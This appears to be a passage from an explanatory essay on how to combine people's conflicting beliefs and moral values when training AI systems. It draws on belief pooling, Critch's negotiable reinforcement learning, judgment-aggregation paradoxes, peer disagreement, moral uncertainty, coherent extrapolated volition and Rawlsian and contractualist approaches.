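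Averaging beliefs can also discard information. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, without seeing the other's draw. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls are white. An observer asks each person for the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Both say 10 per cent, so the average is also 10 per cent. But a person would give that answer only after drawing a white ball, since the total is then even only if the other person also drew one. Both must have drawn white, so the total is certainly even.

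New evidence creates another difficulty. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second man may have a superior weapon.

| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's beliefs | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second man's beliefs | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Both men then learn that there is no better weapon. The first man's chance of winning is 83 per cent if the group averages the men's beliefs and then updates the average, but 72 per cent if the men update their beliefs before averaging. In this version, the second man does not mind dying, and the group favours the duel if the first man's chance is above 80 per cent, so its decision depends on the order. Dietrich shows that a geometric average avoids this problem. With two people, it multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root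 and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first man's chance is then just over 80 per cent in either order. But a geometric average would still give 10 per cent in the urn example.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, conclude that one theorem should not settle both what society should believe and how it should weigh people's interests, because the first is a question about evidence and the second is a question of ethics. They prove one result that makes society's utility a weighted sum of individuals' utilities without restricting its beliefs, and another that restricts its beliefs without restricting its utility. This separation suits AI training well, since a developer could give doctors' judgments more weight on whether a treatment works without giving doctors' interests more weight than their patients'.

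### An AI that serves two people

Andrew Critch reached a very different result by asking what two people with different beliefs would agree to before they build an AI together. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, looks for policies that nobody could improve for one person without making them worse for the other, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Economists call such policies Pareto optimal. Critch proves that the AI must use each person's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and must shift priority over time towards the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes. After observations o, it chooses the action a that maximises

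w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(a) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(a).

Here w₁ is the first person's starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability they assigned to the observations, and E₁(a) is the utility they would now expect from the action. If both people have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the relative weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If their starting weights are equal, a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and a green cake does the reverse. The table gives the weighted total for each decision.

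| Decision | Weights stay equal | Weights shift, red cake | Weights shift, green cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | **27** | 3 |
| Half each | **20** | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 | **27** |

With fixed equal weights, the robot always halves the cake, and each person gets 20. With shifting weights, it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly. Each person expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it. Critch and Russell show that no fixed weights could give them both this much.

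The policy is in effect a bet, and a bet can be fair if both sides understand it and accept it freely. Critch also has a practical reason to want such agreements. Two countries that cannot agree on how to share a powerful AI may race to build separate ones, with less time to make them safe.

But the cake bet has the same flaw as the duel. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30, while halving the cake would give a total of 40. Each person needs a chance of more than two in three of winning to gain from the bet, and no single belief about the colour can give both of them such a chance. Both find the bet attractive only because at least one of them is wrong. If the robot pooled their beliefs and values separately, with equal weights, it would halve the cake.

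The effect is much larger in a system that runs for a long time. Suppose Alice gave each of the AI's observations a probability of 80 per cent and Bob gave each 40 per cent. If they start with equal weights, Alice's share rises to 67 per cent after one observation, 89 per cent after three and 99.9 per cent after ten. Bob's interests then count for almost nothing, even in decisions unrelated to his poor predictions. On the uncertainty reading, it makes sense to trust Alice's forecasts more, but it does not follow that her comfort or health matters more than Bob's.

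Critch acknowledges several limits. A policy can be Pareto optimal and still unfair, for example if it serves Alice and ignores Bob. People may also have reason to misreport their beliefs. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have chosen not to revise them further. If Alice has evidence that Bob has not seen, the two should discuss sharing it before they bet. Critch and Russell add that the loser must still be willing to honour the agreement after the bet is settled.

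Shifting priority is therefore easiest to defend when two well-informed owners knowingly accept it. Users of a public chatbot have not agreed to it, and it would give less weight to people with less access to good information. The developer of a public chatbot should let accuracy affect the chatbot's beliefs but not how much each user's interests count.

### Consistent people with inconsistent majorities

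Separating beliefs from values means asking people several linked questions, which creates another problem. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts judge three claims about the year 2050: greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration; if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice; and the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice.

| | Gases exceed the level | If they do, no ice | No ice |
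|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Expert 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Expert 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts the first two claims and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Combining numerical estimates can produce the same kind of inconsistency. In another of their examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median estimates of the first two multiply to 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians also produces a mismatch.

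Courts have long faced this problem. Slavkovik describes three judges who must find for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges think there was a contract and two think there was a breach, but only one thinks there was both. The plaintiff wins if the court derives the verdict from a majority vote on each reason, which is called the premise-based procedure, but loses if the judges vote directly on the verdict. Legal scholars still discuss when each method is appropriate.

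### Asking for preferences or for reasons

When developers ask annotators only to pick the better reply, they collect only verdicts. Suppose instead that three annotators compare the warm and blunt replies to a nervous speaker and also answer two questions. Each annotator prefers the warm reply only if they answer yes to both.

| | Does the warm reply calm people? | Does calming them matter more than brevity? | Preferred reply |
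|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Warm |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | Blunt |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | Blunt |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Blunt |

The blunt reply wins the overall vote two to one. But the first question is factual, so the developer can test it instead of counting votes. If the warm reply calms people, annotator 3 should switch to it, and it wins. If it doesn't, annotator 1 should switch to the blunt one, and all three agree. The second question is about values, and more evidence about calmness will not settle it, so the developer needs a fair way to combine the answers.

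Overall preferences are enough when people know what they will get, such as a shorter or longer answer. Reasons are more useful when a choice depends on effects that annotators cannot see, such as whether a reply will help someone or make them more anxious. The study of fairness in bail decisions suggested that disputes that look moral may come partly from different beliefs about effects. People's reasons also include how they rank conflicting principles, which *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses to explain annotators' disagreements.

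Stated reasons are not always reliable. People may invent them after choosing, and those who know how the developer will use their answers can lie to get the result they want. If the developer used majority votes on the two questions, annotator 2 could get the blunt reply chosen by falsely denying that the warm one calms people. The developer can prevent this by testing whether the warm reply calms people instead of putting that question to a vote.

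Agreement on a reason can also be spurious. In an example from Dietrich, everyone believes that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. Some believe it because they think government advisers predicted harm and are right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and are wrong. A developer can't trace every belief to its source, but can ask for reasons on a sample of items and follow up where the answers depend on a checkable fact. The sample should include some items that all the annotators agreed on, since spurious unanimity won't appear among the disputed ones.

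## Is moral disagreement uncertainty about a right answer?

Many philosophers think that at least some moral questions have right answers. If they do, people who disagree about euthanasia or eating meat may be giving evidence about those answers, as the uncertainty reading assumes. But moral questions are hard to test, which can lead people to assume that they have no right answers and that the conflict reading always fits them. For example, a developer can test whether a warm reply calms people, but it is harder to imagine a test of whether calming them matters more than brevity.

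Suppose Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric thinks it is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) sets out several accounts of such a dispute.

| Position | What the dispute consists of | What a developer learns from the two judgments |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral realism:** some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks | One of them has a false belief | Evidence, possibly weak, about the moral truth |
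| **Simple subjectivism:** moral claims report the speaker's own attitude | Nothing, because each correctly reports a different attitude | What each person approves of |
| **Non-cognitivism:** moral judgments are attitudes or desires, not beliefs | Their attitudes clash | What each person wants |
| **Assessor relativism:** the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of whoever assesses it | They accept and reject the same claim, and each can be right by their own standards | What each person's standards imply |

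A common objection to simple subjectivism is that Jane and Eric clearly do contradict each other. The other positions avoid this problem in different ways. On any of them, some moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts, which a developer can check without first deciding which position is correct.

### When an equal disagrees

If there are moral truths, a developer needs to know how much one person's judgment should count against another's. Philosophers usually approach this through simpler cases. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is more tired or has had more wine this evening. Christensen argues that each should consider the two answers about equally likely.

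Philosophers call two such people epistemic peers, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. In his main argument, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident of being right whenever you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you could be more than 99.99 per cent sure that you had been right more often than your friend. Elga considers it absurd that you could discover you were the better judge merely by noticing that you disagreed.

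Christensen uses an example to challenge the suggestion that both people can be reasonable and keep their own opinions. Two doctors have studied the same patient. One thinks theory A is 65 per cent likely to explain the illness, and the other thinks it is 35 per cent likely. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's estimate equally well.

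Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence people started with. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20 per cent likely. One person reads it correctly, but a peer misreads it as 80 per cent. The equal weight view implies that both should move to 50 per cent. The view also works badly if both are wrong. If the evidence supports 30 per cent and they arrive at 70 and 90, they should apparently settle on 80.

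On Kelly's "total evidence view", the original evidence and people's opinions both count, and their relative weight varies from case to case. For example, a mathematician who has found a valid proof should still become less confident if many colleagues independently call it unsound. Elga's horse-race argument does not refute Kelly's view, because Kelly never lets people favour their own judgment by a fixed amount in every disagreement.

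The equal weight view also seems to undermine itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes it, so anyone who does should become less confident in it. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, philosophers have since responded largely negatively to views of this kind.

In ethics, the equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment on almost everything controversial. Elga answers with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion and need not give Beth's view equal weight. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*,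 also denies that views like the equal weight view lead to an implausible scepticism about morality.

Elga's answer may work for Ann, but it would be risky for developers. If they trusted only annotators who gave the "right" answers to related moral questions, they would end up with panels that agreed with them. Christensen's approach is safer because he asks people to judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on the reasoning in dispute. He adds that disagreement is common where evidence is thin or people are bad at assessing it, and that people should be less confident in such fields, which include parts of morality and politics. Fazelpour and Fleisher apply the idea to training data, arguing that if annotators disagreed a lot about certain posts, we should be less confident in a system trained on their labels.

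### When neither side is at fault

Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, describes a different possibility, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. His examples are mostly about taste, where he thinks the idea is most intuitive. If one user finds a blunt reply pleasant and another finds it unpleasant, they seem to disagree, but neither seems to be wrong.

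Relativists such as Kölbel and John MacFarlane explain this by making truth depend on a standpoint. If moral truth works this way, the claim that eating meat is wrong can be true by Jane's standards and false by Eric's. This view would fit the conflict reading well, because more annotators would show how common each set of standards is but not which one is correct.

But it doesn't follow that a developer should treat Jane and Eric equally. Anyone who assesses their dispute must use some standards, and by those standards at most one of them is right. A developer who shares Jane's standards could consistently call Eric's view false and train a chatbot to argue against it. The idea that both deserve a say is itself a moral claim, and relativism gives it no special support. The view that there are no moral facts doesn't support it either, because if that view is right, it isn't a fact that people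 deserve a say.

Disagreement can still be a reason to think again. Sodoma (2023) observes that people often explain this by assuming that a moral disagreement means somebody has made a mistake. Relativists need another explanation. Eric may learn from Jane's arguments that his view conflicts with his own standards. For example, he may object to cruelty to dogs but find no relevant difference between dogs and pigs. Developers who ask for reasons as well as verdicts can find such inconsistencies whichever account of morality is true.

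### Why a share of people is not a probability

Someone who believes in moral truths but doesn't know what they are still has to act. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes one way to do so, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*. They recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

expected choiceworthiness of option a = Σ (over theories t) C(t) × W_t(a).

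Here C(t) is the credence in theory t, meaning how likely one thinks t is to be true, and W_t(a) is how good or bad option a is if t is true.

Suppose an AI system runs a fish farm. It can stun the fish before killing them, or use a cheaper method that causes them pain. Everyone agrees on these facts, but 30 per cent of people think fish pain matters greatly and 70 per cent think it doesn't matter morally. The table gives each option's value under the two views.

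| | If the pain matters greatly | If the pain does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Stun the fish | 0 | −1 |
| Use the cheaper method | −10 | 0 |

A developer who treated the share of people holding each view as a credence in that view would stun the fish, because stunning scores 0.7 × −1 = −0.7 and the cheaper method scores 0.3 × −10 = −3. If the developer had instead studied the arguments and thought it only 5 per cent likely that the pain matters, stunning would score −0.95 and the cheaper method −0.5. The developer would then choose the cheaper method, as they would at any credence below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

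The difference can also favour a minority. If only 5 per cent of people thought the pain mattered but the arguments justified a credence of 30 per cent, the developer should stun the fish. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority in many societies, and their numbers were a poor guide to whether they were right.

A vote would settle yet another question, since the cheaper method would win 70 to 30 whatever the developer's credence. Asking how much each person minds would not reproduce the table either, because the −10 represents how bad the pain is if it matters. That may have little to do with how upset the 30 per cent would be.

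The number of people who hold a view can be evidence for it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable and independent those people are, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 30 of 100 people hold a view and 70 reject it, and the developer initially thought the view was equally likely to be true or false. The table shows how likely the view is to be true under different assumptions.

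| Assumption about the 100 people | Probability that the 30 are right |
|---|---|
| Each is right 60% of the time, independently | About 1 in 11 million |
| Each is right 60% of the time, but there are only ten independent opinions, split 3 to 7 | 16% |
| Each is right 50.5% of the time, independently | 31% |
| Each is right 40% of the time, independently | Almost certain |

The probability comes close to 30 per cent only if people do barely better than tossing a coin. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* reports Bogosian's (2017) argument that, because people disagree so widely about ethics, a judgment based on a single theory is statistically unlikely to be right. That would follow if every theory had similar support, but one theory may have much better arguments than its rivals.

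People's moral opinions are unlikely to be independent of one another. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that most of their Harvard-trained contemporaries rejected. Cohen attributed this to their teachers' influence. Kelly concludes that such opinions should count for much less than if everyone had thought the question through alone. Families, religions and schools influence moral views in the same way, so a thousand similar answers may amount to only a few independent opinions.

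Evolution may be another common influence. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider arguments that the evolutionary origins of our values give us reason to doubt them, and they favour a parliamentary approach to AI alignment. In the best-known version of a moral parliament, imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of moral theories, and each theory gets seats in proportion to our credence in it. If seats were allocated by popularity instead, the parliament would be a way to represent the public rather than to handle moral uncertainty.

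*Accounting for Context* (2026) describes another difficulty with basing an AI system's moral uncertainty on people's judgments. It proves that many ways of combining judgments from different contexts can rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. Suppose everyone rates option A at 8 and option B at 7 when calm, and A at 4 and B at 3 under time pressure. If 90% of A's ratings come from people under pressure and 90% of B's come from calm people, A averages 4.4 and B averages 6.6, so B ranks higher. The paper suggests collecting richer information through structured dialogue and argument.

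Expected choiceworthiness has problems even if the credences are sound. The −10 and the −1 in the fish example must be on the same scale, but moral theories have no common unit. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest ways to put theories on a common scale, and recommend a version of the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. An extreme theory can also dominate the result even when its credence is low. If a theory with a credence of one in a thousand gave the cheaper method a value of −10,000, it would outweigh everything else in the example.

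### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", a way to guide a very powerful AI without first working out which moral theory is true. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had spent longer developing together. It would act where these idealised wishes agreed.

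In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. An AI that followed his instruction would give him the wrong box, while one that worked out what he would want with better information would give him box B.

Where wishes still differed, Yudkowsky thought the AI should need more agreement to steer people towards a narrow outcome than to prevent one, rather than take a vote. This would protect minorities from some ambitious plans but leave many disputes unsettled.

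The main objection is that people's idealised wishes may not agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls moral disagreements "radical" if they would persist in the best conditions people could hope for. One possible example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied violence among white Americans. They found that a "culture of honor", which permits harsh responses to minor insults, was more common in the South than in the North. They traced it to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violent retaliation helped protect livestock. John Doris and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the facts, so it might survive idealisation.

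Others think it is too early to say. David Brink argues that many people have not reflected systematically on their moral beliefs, and the evidence about honour doesn't show that the difference would survive such reflection. Derek Parfit thought secular moral reasoning was still young, and that people could reasonably hope for more agreement. Self-interest may also keep people from accepting moral views that would condemn their own behaviour.

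Philosophers do not agree on what counts as a distortion either. Some would remove the influence of emotion from moral judgment, while others think emotions can help people see what matters. Whoever designs the idealisation would have to choose between these views, and the choice could determine whether people's idealised wishes agree. Nobody can run the full process and check the result, so a developer's claim to be following humanity's idealised wishes would be hard to disprove.

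### Fair terms without agreement on the truth

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls argued that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, because the evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their experiences affect how they judge hard cases. He called these sources of disagreement the "burdens of judgment".

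Rawls accepted that one religion or moral theory may be true, but he thought its followers should not use state power to impose it on people who can reasonably reject it. He argued that the basic rules of society should rest on reasons that citizens with different beliefs could accept. For example, a believer might support freedom of worship for religious reasons, and an atheist might support it to protect individual liberty. Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus".

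Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this approach to AI in 2020. He argued that the central task is not to discover the true moral principles for AI but to find fair ones that people can endorse on reflection, despite their different moral beliefs. He considered three ways to find them:

- looking for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights
- asking what people would choose without knowing their own place in society, an idea he took from Rawls
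- combining people's views through voting or other democratic procedures.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two popular goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both leave too much undecided when a system affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to them. For example, if an AI system screens tenants exactly as a landlord intends, that gives a rejected applicant no reason to accept the decision. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process.

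The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on Gabriel's earlier work and on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two people want something that only one can have, and one person's claim is twice as strong as the other's, a lottery could give them chances of two thirds and one third. The talk recommends adding some randomness to automated decisions. This could help people who would otherwise lose by a small margin every time, but it would be a poor way to choose between a true and a false answer.

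Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on contractualism, the family of theories that base moral rules on what people could agree to. They object to combining everyone's preferences into one target for a single powerful AI, and would prefer many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for that system. They also criticise developers for confusing a judgment about whether an output meets a particular norm with a person's overall preference. For example, an annotator may think a blunt reply is right for a public-speaking coach and still prefer a warm one from a companion app.

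This would remove some conflicts, because people who want different things from AI in general may agree about what a coach should do. It works less well for a general chatbot, which can be a coach, a companion and a source of medical information in one conversation. Somebody also has to decide who takes part in each agreement, because the users of a persuasive writing tool might accept norms that harm the people who read its output.

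Real negotiations would also be too slow for most everyday decisions. Resource-rational contractualism is a proposal to have AI systems estimate what the affected people would agree to, using quicker methods where they are good enough. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. But an estimated agreement is not consent, and the system's estimate could be wrong for the people whose views it has the least information about.

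### Who counts as reasonable?

Rawls's answer depends heavily on how he defines "reasonable". He calls people reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them if others do, and if they accept that the burdens of judgment lead to lasting disagreement. Someone who wants to impose a religion by force does not qualify. Critics object that this definition makes agreement too easy, because it excludes the people most likely to refuse. The requirement to justify rules to every reasonable person is also a moral principle, and many people reject it, including some who think a true moral view should prevail.

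Rawls can reply that any account of fairness must exclude demands to dominate others. This reply is persuasive in extreme cases, but less so when a developer excludes a group whose opinions it merely finds strange or offensive. A company could call its critics unreasonable and then claim that all reasonable people accept its rules. Rawls was also writing about the basic institutions of a state, whose laws people can't easily escape, so his argument applies more strongly to a government's AI system or a dominant platform than to one of many chatbots people can choose from.

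The law faces a similar problem with the "reasonable person", whose conduct sets the standard for negligence. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, notes that courts can base this standard on what the community actually accepts or treat it as an ideal. He studies ways to combine people's views of what is acceptable, and mentions the political slant of a language model's answers as one application. In an example based on his figures, three people judge which positions on a left–right scale are acceptable for a chatbot. One accepts positions 1 to 6, another 2 to 3, and the third 4 to 5.

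| Rule | Acceptable positions |
|---|---|
| Use the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit | 1 to 6 |
| Use the median lower limit and the median upper limit | 2 to 5 |
| Accept each position that a majority accepts | 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, but nothing between |

The majority rule oddly allows positions on both sides of the middle but not the middle itself. The median rule avoids this by setting each limit separately. It allows a position of 3.5 even though two of the three people reject it, one as too far right and the other as too far left. Under Miller's assumptions about what people want, nobody can gain by misreporting their range.

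Such a rule describes what a community tolerates, and its limits shift with opinion. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, it could place abolitionists outside the acceptable range. A developer who wants to exclude a view as unreasonable therefore needs to show what is wrong with it, and cannot rely on how few people hold it.
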